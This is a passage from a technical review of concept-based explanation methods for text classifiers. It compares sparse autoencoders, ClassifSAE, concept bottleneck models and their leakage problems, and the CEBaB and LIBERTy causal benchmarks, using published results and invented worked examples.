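Le Bail and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on one vector per text, taken from the token that the language model uses to predict the label. The autoencoder has twice as many features as the vector has dimensions, and only ten can be active at once. Many of these features may be unrelated to the classification task.

Their method, ClassifSAE, therefore passes a small subset of the features to a linear classifier, which learns to reproduce the language model's predicted labels. Training both parts together concentrates information about the labels in this subset, and the analyst keeps only these features as concepts. A further penalty discourages any feature from being active in more than 10% of the texts. The training loss is

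$$L = 0.01\,L_{\text{reconstruction}} + L_{\text{classifier}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{activity}}$$

### Comparing the methods

Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with ConceptSHAP, HI-Concept, an ordinary sparse autoencoder and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions. They extracted 20 concepts from each of seven language models, from BERT (110 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The four datasets were AG News, IMDB and two sets of tweets, one labelled for offensive language and the other for sentiment.

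They define the following measures:

- **Recovery accuracy** is the share of texts for which the model predicts the same label from the reconstruction as from the original representation. Unlike completeness, it compares the result with the model's own predictions and not with the true labels.
- **Label-flip rate** is the share of texts whose predicted label changes when one concept is removed from the reconstruction.
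- **Total variation distance** is half the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities. If removing a concept lowers Sports from 0.7 to 0.4 and raises World from 0.2 to 0.5, the distance is 0.3.

An analyst can average the effect of removing a concept over all texts (the global effect) or only over those where the concept is active (the conditional effect). If a concept is active in 2% of texts and removing it flips half of their labels, the global flip rate is 1% and the conditional rate is 50%. The global rate measures the concept's influence on the whole dataset, while the conditional rate helps find rare concepts with a strong influence.

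The table shows the published results averaged over the seven models and four datasets. Coherence is higher when texts that activate the same concept have more similar meanings.

| Method | Recovery accuracy (%) | Conditional flip rate (%) | Coherence | Texts activating a concept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98.2 | 3.1 | 0.02 | 100 |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8 | 3.4 | 0.28 | 32 |
| HI-Concept | 99.2 | 21.0 | 0.12 | 51 |
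| Sparse autoencoder | 94.9 | 6.9 | 0.19 | 30 |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9 | 13.4 | 0.41 | 9 |

HI-Concept had the highest flip rate for six of the seven models. The exception was Llama, where ClassifSAE reached 17.6% and HI-Concept 7.3%. ClassifSAE was also faster, taking 14 minutes on AG News with Llama, while HI-Concept took 84. These results come from a single random seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

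The ranking depends on reporting conditional effects. Multiplying each method's flip rate by its activation rate gives a very rough estimate of the global effect of removing one concept. The estimate is about 11% for HI-Concept, 3% for ICA and 1% for ClassifSAE, whose concepts are active in few texts. ClassifSAE therefore seems better for finding specific influences than the concepts with the largest overall effect.

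Concepts can recover a model's predictions well even when no single concept matters. On IMDB with GPT-J, ConceptSHAP's concepts recovered 99.7% of the predictions, but removing any one of them flipped no labels. The concepts may duplicate each other, as in the Shapley example above. By contrast, removing a HI-Concept concept from DeBERTa on AG News flipped 81% of labels when the concept was active. These concepts were active in 26% of texts on average, close to each label's 25% share, so they may largely duplicate the labels.

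### Recovering the sign for a pair of labels

Flip rates and total variation distance measure the size of a change, not which label the concept favours. ClassifSAE's small classifier makes a signed score easy to compute because it is a single linear layer. If $a_{kj}$ is its weight from concept $j$ to label $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant, the margin of label $k$ over label $l$ is

$$z_k - z_l = (b_k - b_l) + \sum_j (a_{kj} - a_{lj})\, s_j$$

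Each term of the sum is one concept's contribution. The following invented numbers show how this could work for the basketball report.

| Concept | Strength | Weight for World | Weight for Sports | Contribution to World against Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News agency tag | 3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Basketball | 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −1.8 |
| Olympics | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

With equal constants, World beats Sports by 0.6. Without the tag, Sports would win by 2.4. If the tag's weight for Business is 1.0, the tag raises World's score relative to Business by only 0.6, so it mainly separates World from Sports.

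Le Bail and colleagues instead assign each concept to the label whose texts activate it most strongly on average. This measures association, so it could differ from the signed score. For example, a concept may be common in World articles and still favour Business when the classifier compares those two labels.

The signed scores explain the small classifier, which only imitates the language model. To explain the language model itself, an analyst has to remove the concept from the reconstruction and measure how the model's margin changes. If the reconstruction feeds directly into a linear output layer, the margin falls by the contrastive concept importance score, $s_j\,(u \cdot v_j)$.

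### What should a discovered concept be called?

A discovered direction has no name, and *ConSim* says how to represent it to people is still an open question. Jourdan and colleagues mask each word or clause in turn, measure how far the concept's strength falls, and choose a name by hand from the most influential passages. They acknowledge that the name depends on who chooses it. Le Bail and colleagues give GPT-4 the 20 sentences that activate a concept most and ask for two keywords. Either way, the name is an interpretation of the strongest examples and may not fit texts that activate the concept more weakly.

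A direction may also combine unrelated ideas. Kerrigan and colleagues asked five doctoral students who knew about sparse autoencoders to explore one with 6,144 features, trained on a BERT classifier of AG News. Some features had no clear interpretation, and the behavior of others was hard to reproduce with new examples. This was partly because the tool showed only short snippets, while words elsewhere in the article could affect whether a feature was active.

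Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, treated each neuron in the last hidden layer of a small AG News classifier as a possible concept. They named 53 neurons from the distinctive words in the articles that activated them most, then tested the names on sentences GPT-4 wrote with and without each named concept. They counted a name as confirmed if at least 80% of the sentences with the concept strongly activated the neuron. This confirmed 31 names, of which 25 passed again on a second set of sentences.

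Even the confirmed names may be too specific. Seven of the 25 neurons had names made up of "Iraq", "Baghdad" and "Gaza Strip". A neuron that responds to any report about war or foreign politics would probably pass the same test, unless the sentences without the concept included reports about other countries' wars. Near misses like these would test a name more strictly.

### How coherent are the concepts?

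Early results on text were mixed. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification* that ConceptSHAP had not produced meaningful concepts for BERT text classifiers. They want a method that divides the evidence for "sports" into groups such as roles ("player", "coach"), games ("basketball", "soccer") and leagues ("NBA", "NHL"). Zhao and colleagues' examples from AG News show some progress. One ConceptSHAP concept had keywords such as "one", "two", "new" and "first", while a HI-Concept concept had "NBA", "football", "Yankees" and "league". But the second concept mixes the groups that Shi and colleagues wanted to separate, and adds little to the label Sports.

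Jourdan and colleagues compared discovered concepts with human annotations. They trained RoBERTa to predict whether a beer review's overall rating was above 3 out of 5, then looked for concepts that matched passages about particular aspects of the beer in 994 annotated reviews. With 20 concepts, the best match had an F1 score of 69% for appearance, 48% for taste, 38% for aroma and 32% for palate. The average was 47%, compared with 41% for the best competing method, which had to train its own classifier. However, they chose the best-matching concepts using the same annotated reviews, so the scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

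The coherence column in the comparison above uses ConceptSim, a measure from Le Bail and colleagues. They turn each text into a vector with a separate sentence encoder, then compute the average cosine similarity between texts that activate the same concept. The table gives a standardised version, in which 0 means these texts are no more alike than random pairs from the dataset. In their detailed results, another method scored higher than ClassifSAE in 6 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, although Le Bail and colleagues write that ClassifSAE scored highest in all of them. Three of the six were on IMDB, where the unstandardised scores of all five methods lay between 0.29 and 0.32, so the measure hardly distinguishes them there.

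ConceptSim is also biased towards concepts tied to a particular subject. Sports reports resemble each other, so a concept that merely repeats the label Sports can score well. Negation and politeness occur in texts about every subject, so a direction that represented either of them perfectly might score close to 0.

Another approach is to test whether the concepts help someone predict the classifier's output. *ConSim* does this with language models in place of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanations, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the concepts were understandable.

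The results also depend on the number of concepts and the layer. For BERT on AG News, Zhao and colleagues found that five concepts had the greatest impact, while training failed with 50 or 100. At the last layer, concepts were more coherent, but most corresponded to a single label. Earlier layers produced concepts that spanned several labels, including one made up mostly of adjectives. An analyst looking for unexpected influences should therefore try several layers, even if the concepts are harder to name.

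Once a concept has a tentative name, the analyst can test it by editing the text. For the basketball report, the analyst would delete the "(AFP)" tag and run the classifier again. If the label changed to Sports, that would be evidence of the tag's influence that doesn't depend on the concept's name or on how well the autoencoder reconstructed the representation.

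## Can a classifier be built so that its concept weights are the explanation?

In ClassifSAE, a small linear classifier gives every discovered concept an exact, signed contribution, but it only imitates the language model being explained. A concept bottleneck model builds such a layer into the classifier itself. It first scores the text on a list of named concepts, then computes the label from those scores alone, usually with a linear layer.

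### Reading a contribution from the weights

As in ClassifSAE, the contribution of concept $j$ to label $k$ against label $l$ is the text's score $s_j$ times the difference between the concept's weights for the two labels:

$$s_j\,(a_{kj} - a_{lj})$$

Suppose a bottleneck model sorts restaurant reviews into "positive", "mixed" and "negative". It scores three concepts as +1 (praised), −1 (criticised) or 0 (not mentioned). One review praises the food but criticises the service and the prices. With the invented weights below and no added constants, the logits are 1, 2 and 1, so the label is "mixed".

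| Concept | Score | Weight for positive | Weight for mixed | Weight for negative | Mixed against positive | Mixed against negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 3 |
| Service | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Prices | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Total margin | | | | | 1 | 1 |

The bad service supports "mixed" over "positive" but doesn't affect the choice between "mixed" and "negative". Getting these numbers doesn't require fitting a concept direction, choosing an eraser or rewriting the review.

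The concept weights explain exactly only the step from the concept scores to the label. According to the weights, turning the criticism of the service into praise would lower the margin of "mixed" over "positive" by 4. But rewriting the review that way might also change the score that the network gives the food, and the margin would then change by a different amount.

### Where the concepts come from

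People can label the concepts. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) uses concepts such as food, which a review can present as positive, negative or unknown. Few datasets have concept labels, but where they exist, training on them lowers accuracy only slightly, if at all. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared bottleneck models trained on human concept labels with an ordinary RoBERTa classifier. The bottleneck models scored 66.9% against RoBERTa's 68.2% on restaurant reviews, 88.3% against 88.2% on beer reviews and 97.9% against 98.1% on hotel reviews.

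A language model can both propose the concepts and score texts on them. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) starts with no concepts and shows GPT-4 training texts that the current model gets wrong. For example, if a three-star and a five-star review both praise the food and the atmosphere, but only the five-star review praises the choice of dishes, GPT-4 might propose "menu variety". The system keeps the concept if it improves predictions on a sample of training texts. After 30 rounds there are at most 30 concepts. GPT-4 scores each text by answering a fixed question about every concept, so classifying one text takes many calls to a large model. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) uses simple adjectives as concepts for recognising hate speech, because language models can judge well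 whether an adjective fits a text.

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) reduce the cost with CB-LLM. They ask ChatGPT for concepts typical of each label, 216 in total for AG News, and score a text on each concept by the similarity of their sentence embeddings. Then they correct these scores using the true labels. If ChatGPT listed a concept under Sports, they set its score to zero in every training text with another label. A network learns to predict the corrected scores, and a sparse linear layer computes the label from its predictions.

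Hundreds of concepts are hard to read. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, look for a small set that is still enough for the task. Their method, CT-CBM, uses a small language model to name the topics of each text, then groups similar topics into candidate concepts. It adds candidates in stages, giving priority to those that matter to an already fine-tuned classifier and are easy to detect in its representations. It stops when further information from the representation would hardly improve accuracy. The final models had 12 to 19 concepts, while two competing methods used 41 to 78.

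### What does the bottleneck cost in accuracy?

The table compares each bottleneck model on AG News with the ordinary classifier from the same study. The last two rows come from *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026), whose model learns its concepts during training and names them afterwards.

| Bottleneck model | Accuracy (%) | Ordinary classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ludan and colleagues | 86.0 | 91.2 (DeBERTa) |
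| CB-LLM without corrected scores | 90.1 | 95.1 (RoBERTa) |
| CB-LLM with corrected scores | 94.5 | 95.1 (RoBERTa) |
| CT-CBM, 12 concepts | 90.6 | 91.0 (BERT) |
| Gated Concept Adapters, trained end to end | 94.4 | 94.8 (RoBERTa) |
| Gated Concept Adapters on a frozen, fine-tuned encoder | 95.1 | 94.8 (RoBERTa) |

The rows aren't comparable with each other, partly because Ludan and colleagues generally used only 250 texts for training and 250 for testing. The loss in performance also depends on the task. Their model averaged 89.6% on three sentiment datasets, against 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, but on fake news it scored 75.5% against 95.0%. They suggest that some tasks don't split into concepts whose effects simply add up, since whether a claim is true can depend on when somebody made it. CT-CBM matched BERT on four of five datasets, but on medical abstracts it scored 56.7% against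 62.7%.

Another problem with the fake news model was that GPT-4 often scored its concepts differently from crowd workers. For a typical concept, their answers matched 89% of the time on restaurant reviews but only 55% on fake news. One fake news concept was whether a text could be fact-checked, which GPT-4 had to judge without outside sources. Exact weights are of little use if the scores they multiply are wrong, though newer language models would probably score concepts more accurately.

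### When a score carries more than its name

Leakage occurs when a concept's score contains information about the label that doesn't belong to the concept. In the restaurant example, suppose the scores can take any value and the network gives −0.7 to polite complaints about prices and −1.3 to angry ones. Anyone who checks only the sign would find the price concept accurate in both cases. But its contribution to "mixed" against "negative" is −1.4 for the polite review and −2.6 for the angry one. The explanation attributes this difference to prices, although the difference comes from the reviewer's anger.

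*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious case. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts that doctors can read from a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode it in the score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread that the model uses to recommend treatment.

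CB-LLM's correction step seems to make leakage likely. It gives a business report about the sale of a football club a zero for every sports concept, so the network can reproduce the scores only by inferring the label first. That may explain part of the gain from 90.1% to 94.5%. Ranjbar and colleagues also found that CB-LLM's concepts were tied to single labels much more closely than their own, with a purity of 0.82 compared with 0.39 to 0.51.

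An experiment with restaurant and business reviews supports the same conclusion. When Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues removed the concept "overpriced", the predicted label changed from negative to positive for 2,726 reviews. A separate inference model detected clear complaints about overpricing in 79% of them. The model may have missed complaints in the rest, or the concept may also have captured other kinds of dissatisfaction. Crowd workers rated the fit between CB-LLM's concepts and the texts 4.12 out of 5, but they saw only the highest-scoring texts, not texts where a concept was present but scored zero.

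Leakage could plausibly also explain one of the CT-CBM results. When the method's own small language model labelled the concepts in AG News, CT-CBM detected them with an F1 score of only 52.1%, yet its label accuracy was 91.1%, slightly above BERT's. If the predicted label depended only on what the concepts' names mean, twelve concepts detected this poorly should not be enough to reach that accuracy. However, errors in the small model's concept labels could also have lowered the F1 score.

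### Measuring and reducing leakage

The usual definition relies on mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as

$$I(\hat{C}_j; Y) > I(C_j; Y)$$

Here $\hat{C}_j$ is the concept's predicted score, $C_j$ its true value and $Y$ the label. Parisini and colleagues turn this excess into a concepts-task leakage score. A second score measures the excess information that predicted concepts carry about each other. In their experiments, these scores were better than earlier measures at predicting how well a model responds when people correct its concepts.

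Other tests for leakage use ordinary classifiers. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) predicts the label from the concepts least related to it, once with their true values and once with the model's scores. If the scores predict the label better, they contain information beyond the true values. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), a study of bird images, measures how much accuracy a linear classifier loses when the scores are rounded. For text, this second test could overstate leakage, since a score may legitimately reflect how strongly a reviewer criticised the prices.

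A classifier can have a low leakage score even if its concepts don't determine the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a concepts-task score of 0.052 for an ordinary image bottleneck and 0.098 for a version that represents each concept by a vector, which can hold more information. A third design scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. Most of these measures also need true concept values, which few text datasets have.

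Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four causes: scores that can hold too much detail, a concept list that omits something the label depends on, a final layer that cannot combine the concepts properly, and too little emphasis on concept accuracy in training. The strictest remedy is a hard bottleneck, which trains the concept scorer and the final layer separately and rounds each score to 0 or 1 before the final layer. Training then no longer rewards scores that carry extra information, and they consider leakage impossible in such a model. However, a scorer that marks the food as bad in every angry review would still pass on information about the reviewer's anger.

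Rounding also doesn't help if a concept just restates the label. Three of the researchers who built the GPT-4 bottleneck inspected its concepts on six datasets and judged that 15% directly performed the classification task and another 25% repeated earlier concepts. Duplicates can split the credit between them.

### Side channels

A concept list that leaves something out tends to lower accuracy or cause leakage. Some designs therefore add a side channel, which passes information from the representation to the output without going through the concepts. The logit becomes

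$$z_k = b_k + \sum_j a_{kj}\, s_j + r_k(h)$$

where $b_k$ is a constant and $r_k(h)$ is the side channel's contribution. If it adds 3 to the logit of "positive" in the restaurant example, the label changes to "positive", although the three concepts together still favour "mixed" by 1. Their contributions remain exact but no longer explain the prediction. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose penalising the model during training for relying on the side channel. An explanation could also list the side channel's share of the margin as a separate entry, so that readers can see how much the concepts leave unexplained.

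Even then, the side channel may also encode a named concept, in which case the concept's weight would understate its influence. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues addressed this in a text generator by training its side channel to keep a linear classifier from detecting the concepts in it. On one dataset, switching on a concept then produced text of the intended kind 76% of the time, compared with 21% without this training. CT-CBM uses its side channel only during training, partly to draw leaked information away from the concepts. When accuracy without the side channel reaches 95% of the accuracy with it, the method stops training and deletes the side channel.

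### Do the right concepts carry the effect?

A model can detect its concepts accurately and still base its output on something else. Ranjbar and colleagues test for this by removing the ten concept dimensions that most support a prediction. In their toxicity classifier, this lowered the predicted probability by 0.347 on average, compared with 0.003 for ten random dimensions. This shows that the classifier uses these dimensions, but not that they have a clear meaning. On a dataset of emotions, a version trained without any objective for its concepts had an even larger gap between the two drops.

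Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, try to train the right dependence into the model. Their Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net) adds a concept layer and a new output layer to a frozen network. Each concept is a vector whose length shows whether the concept is present and whose direction shows how it is expressed. The training loss is based on mediation analysis, which divides a cause's effect among the variables that transmit it. It has three main requirements:

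- Replacing an absent concept's vector with one typical of its presence should not change the output.
- The contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the correct output.
- The contributions of all the concepts should add up to their joint effect.

In an aircraft control task, concepts that were present carried 94.5% of the effect on the output in CCW-Net with the new losses. They carried 50.0% in an earlier wrapper, although it identified its two groups of concepts with 91.2% and 98.2% accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the architecture, since CCW-Net reached 88.1% without the new losses. On bird images, where no model used those losses, concepts that were present carried 91.3% of the effect with CCW-Net's architecture and 41.6% with an ordinary concept bottleneck.

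Rountree and colleagues tested the method on aircraft control, a driving game and bird images, but not on text. Noisy concept labels could be an obstacle for text. When the researchers made 10% of the aircraft labels noisy, the share carried by present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy hardly changed. A language model's concept labels may well contain more errors than that, as the fake news result shows.

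### Explaining a classifier already in use

A bottleneck model's weights explain only that model. A company that has been screening job applications with an ordinary classifier can't explain last year's rejections by training a bottleneck model this year. Starting from the old classifier's representations, as CT-CBM and the frozen version of Gated Concept Adapters do, doesn't solve this, because both methods learn a new mapping from the representation to the label.

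Similar accuracy is weak evidence that two classifiers behave alike. On AG News, CT-CBM was right 90.6% of the time and BERT 91.0%. With those accuracies, they could disagree on as few as 0.4% of texts, if their mistakes overlap as much as possible, or as many as 18.4%, if they never misclassify the same text. Bhan and colleagues trained CT-CBM on the true labels and don't report how often it agrees with BERT.

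To explain the old classifier, an analyst would train the bottleneck model on that classifier's outputs, including its mistakes, and measure agreement on new texts. Training on the margins would preserve more information than training on the predicted labels. High agreement shows that the concepts are enough to predict the old classifier's outputs on similar texts, but the old classifier may base those outputs on other features.

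Suppose the old classifier penalises women's names, and the bottleneck model has a concept for career breaks but none for gender. If women's applications mention career breaks much more often, the bottleneck model may agree with the old classifier on most applications while attributing the rejections to career breaks. Changing only the name would change the old classifier's output but not the bottleneck model's. A test of agreement should therefore also compare how much each edit to a text changes the margin in the two models.

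## How accurate are the methods when the true effect is known?

Checking a method's accuracy requires knowing how strongly each concept really influences the classifier, which nobody knows for most classifiers. Comparing methods with each other is a poor substitute, because they can agree and all be wrong. Researchers can instead use pairs of texts that differ in one concept. They run the classifier on both texts, take the change in its output as the concept's true effect for the first text, and check how closely each method estimates that change without seeing the second text. Two benchmarks supply such pairs, and they rank the methods differently. CEBaB uses texts edited by people, and LIBERTy uses an explicit causal model to determine what the second text should contain.

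### Restaurant reviews edited by people

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable. Crowd workers rewrote them to make one concept (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or absent while keeping everything else the same, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five workers then judged the concepts in each text, and five gave the whole text a star rating. For 99% of the edits, the majority agreed that the concept had the intended value.

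An edit is only one person's idea of how the review would have read. CEBaB contains 176 pairs of edits in which two people changed the same review with the same goal. The two edits in most pairs got ratings within one star of each other, but not always the same rating, so even a perfect method would not match the reference exactly.

Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict the star rating and measured how the edits changed its predictions. The table compares these changes with the changes in people's ratings.

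| Change from negative to positive | Effect on BERT's rating (stars) | Effect on people's ratings (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The order is the same, but service and ambiance affect BERT over a third more strongly than they affect people. A faithful explanation of BERT should report these larger effects, not the effects on people.

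They then tested several explanation methods against a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of better food, the baseline finds a real review that praises the food and matches the original on the other three concepts, then uses the classifier's output on that review. Each method returns a vector with one entry per star rating, and Abraham and colleagues measured its distance from the true effect in three ways, where lower is better. Cosine distance (one minus the cosine) depends only on the directions of the two vectors, the length difference only on their sizes, and Euclidean distance on both.

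| Method | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance | Length difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real review with the same concept values | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Regression from concept values to BERT's output | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Average difference between groups of reviews | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
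| Random effect | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

The baseline matched or beat almost every other method. The regression had a lower Euclidean distance, and INLP was about as good as the baseline on direction. Abraham and colleagues concluded that the field needed better methods.

The baseline wasn't very accurate either. TCAV's Euclidean distance and length difference are nearly equal, which suggests that its estimates were close to zero and that the true effects had an average length of about 0.8. If so, a method that always reported "no effect" would have a Euclidean distance of about 0.8, the same as the baseline's.

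TCAV's poor cosine distance of 1.00 probably reflects how the test used the method. The derivative along the food direction is roughly the same whether the analyst asks about better or worse food, but the true effects have opposite signs. If the derivative's cosine with one effect is $c$, its cosine with the other is $-c$. The distances are then $1 - c$ and $1 + c$, which average 1 however good the concept direction is. Abraham and colleagues note that TCAV was given no information about which way the concept changed. An analyst would know this and could reverse the sign.

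### Texts generated from a causal model

Toker and colleagues built LIBERTy, published in January 2026, because they considered CEBaB too simple. CEBaB's texts are short, its four concepts don't influence each other, and its edits only approximate what would have happened if a concept had been different. LIBERTy generates its texts from a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each concept from random noise and the concepts that influence it.

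In the dataset of job applications, for example, education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), and certificates are 0 (no) or 1 (yes). Their equations are

$$E = \text{round}\big(0.4\,(R + A + G) + \varepsilon_E\big), \qquad C = \text{round}\big(0.15\,(E + W) + \varepsilon_C\big)$$

with results outside the allowed range moved to its nearest end. $R$, $A$, $G$ and $W$ are numerical codes for race, age group, gender and work experience, and the $\varepsilon$ terms are noise. Take a white woman ($R = 2$, $G = 0$) in the middle age group ($A = 1$) with six to ten years of experience ($W = 1$), and let the noise be 0.2 for education and 0.1 for certificates. Education is 1.4, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Certificates come to 0.4, which rounds to 0.

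To create the counterfactual, Toker and colleagues change her gender to male ($G = 1$), keep the noise the same and recompute everything that depends on gender. Education becomes 1.8, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. Certificates become 0.55, which rounds to 1. The male version of this applicant therefore has a better degree and a certificate.

GPT-4o then writes a text from each set of values. For both versions, it gets the same template, based on the structure of a real text, and the same persona, which includes a few invented facts. It runs without random sampling, so the same input should always produce the same text.

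| Dataset | Text | Labels | Concepts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | None, verbal, physical | Gender, age, race, tenure, licence, department, seniority | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis, influenza | Seven symptoms | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Not recommended, potential hire, recommended | Gender, race, age, education, socioeconomic status, experience, volunteering, certificates | 998 |

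The equations draw on published studies and statistics, but they aren't meant to describe the real world and don't need to, since the benchmark measures how a classifier responds to the texts. Thirteen annotators checked a sample of the texts and found 94.2% of the intended concept values in them. For CVs the figure was 84.7%, so some CV pairs may not express the change they are supposed to test.

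Toker and colleagues compared eight methods for explaining five classifiers. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen2.5 model on 1,500 texts per dataset, and prompted Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o without training them. The explanation methods were edits by a language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro), five kinds of matching with real texts from the dataset, LEACE, and ConceptSHAP with concept directions from TCAV.

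### Error distance and order-faithfulness

The error distance is the mean of the three distances used for CEBaB. Suppose changing an applicant's gender really changes the probabilities of "interview", "waiting list" and "reject" by (−0.2, −0.1, 0.3), and a method estimates (−0.1, −0.1, 0.2). The cosine distance is 0.02, the Euclidean distance 0.14 and the length difference 0.13, so the error distance is about 0.10.

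Order-faithfulness measures whether a method ranks two concept changes correctly. It turns the ranking condition from the proof by Gat and colleagues into a score. For each text, the researcher subtracts the true effect of one change from that of the other, does the same with the estimated effects, and counts the share of entries whose signs agree. Here is an example with the same three labels:

| | Interview | Waiting list | Reject |
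|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of gender minus true effect of experience | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Estimated effect of gender minus estimated effect of experience | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Signs agree | Yes | No | Yes |

The order-faithfulness is 2/3. Because it depends only on signs, it also suits methods whose scores have an arbitrary scale.

A method that guesses would score 0.5 on average. If its estimates are unrelated to the true effects and equally likely to be positive or negative, each entry has the right sign half the time. The entries always sum to zero, so their signs aren't independent, but this affects only the spread of the scores.

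Exact ties, where the true difference is zero, lower this figure. If a share $t$ of the true differences are ties and the guesser never guesses zero, the expected score is $(1 - t)/2$, or 0.4 when $t = 0.2$. A method that always reports "no effect" scores $t$. Ties are most likely for prompted models, which may give the same answer with near certainty before and after a change.

### Which methods came closest?

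The first two columns of figures are averages over all datasets and classifiers, except for LEACE. Toker and colleagues applied LEACE only to the fine-tuned classifiers for disease detection, where removing a concept has a clear meaning.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | Error for DeBERTa | Error for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder fine-tuned on the labels | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
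| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Matching with a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Matching with a pretrained DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Edits by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| LEACE (disease detection only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | – |

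Matching with a fine-tuned encoder did best, while edits and LEACE ranked concept changes about as well as guessing. The lowest score in the detailed results is 0.10, for edits with Llama on disease detection. It seems unlikely that the edits reversed nearly every ranking, so ties probably explain much of the low score.

The winning method had an advantage in explaining the DeBERTa classifier. Its encoder is also a DeBERTa model, fine-tuned to predict the same labels, so the two networks probably represent texts similarly. For Llama on CVs, its error was 0.42, no better than the 0.41 of a general sentence encoder. For GPT-4o on CVs, edits had the lowest error of any method, 0.43 compared with 0.50 for the fine-tuned encoder. The overall ranking is therefore not a reliable guide for auditing a commercial language model.

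The method's success on LIBERTy also conflicts with an earlier result. When Gat and colleagues fine-tuned a sentence encoder to predict star ratings and used it for matching on CEBaB, the error was 0.66, no better than picking a random review with the new concept value. This is to be expected, because an encoder trained to predict the label puts texts with the same label close together. The nearest match then tends to get the same prediction as the original, so the estimated effect is too small. Toker and colleagues attribute the success on LIBERTy to representations that suit the task, but this doesn't explain why such representations failed on CEBaB. Someone should replicate the LIBERTy result before auditors depend on it.

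LEACE's low score may reflect how it was tested rather than the method itself. According to the appendix, Toker and colleagues fitted the eraser to the last layer's representations but applied it at the embedding layer, where the network first turns words into vectors. A direction that encodes a headache in one layer may not encode it in another. LEACE also moves a text towards the average for a symptom, whereas the reference may remove the symptom or make it stronger. For the same three classifiers and dataset, the average error was 0.59 for edits and 0.29 for the fine-tuned encoder.

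ConceptSHAP produces only global scores, so Toker and colleagues tested whether it correctly ranks whole concepts by the total size of their average effects. Its order-faithfulness averaged 0.41 over nine combinations of classifier and dataset. Over all 15 combinations, edits averaged 0.62 and the fine-tuned encoder 0.84. Individual scores are noisy because seven concepts give only 21 pairs to rank, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The evidence gives no sign that ConceptSHAP is better than guessing, though it doesn't show that it is worse.

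### Why did edits do well on one benchmark and badly on the other?

On CEBaB, Gat and colleagues found that edits by language models were clearly more accurate than matches. Toker and colleagues argue that this test measured how well the models imitate human editors. Both people and language models change as little of a text as they can, so their edits resemble each other, especially in short reviews. The best editor was the T5 model trained on CEBaB's own human edits, which fits this argument.

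A classifier's response to a human edit is a real effect of that edit, so the claim that human edits don't test causal effects at all goes too far. CEBaB and LIBERTy define a concept's effect differently, and neither definition is wrong. In CEBaB, one aspect of the meal changes and the others stay the same, so the reference is close to a direct effect. In LIBERTy, the change also spreads to every concept that depends on the changed one, so the reference is a total effect.

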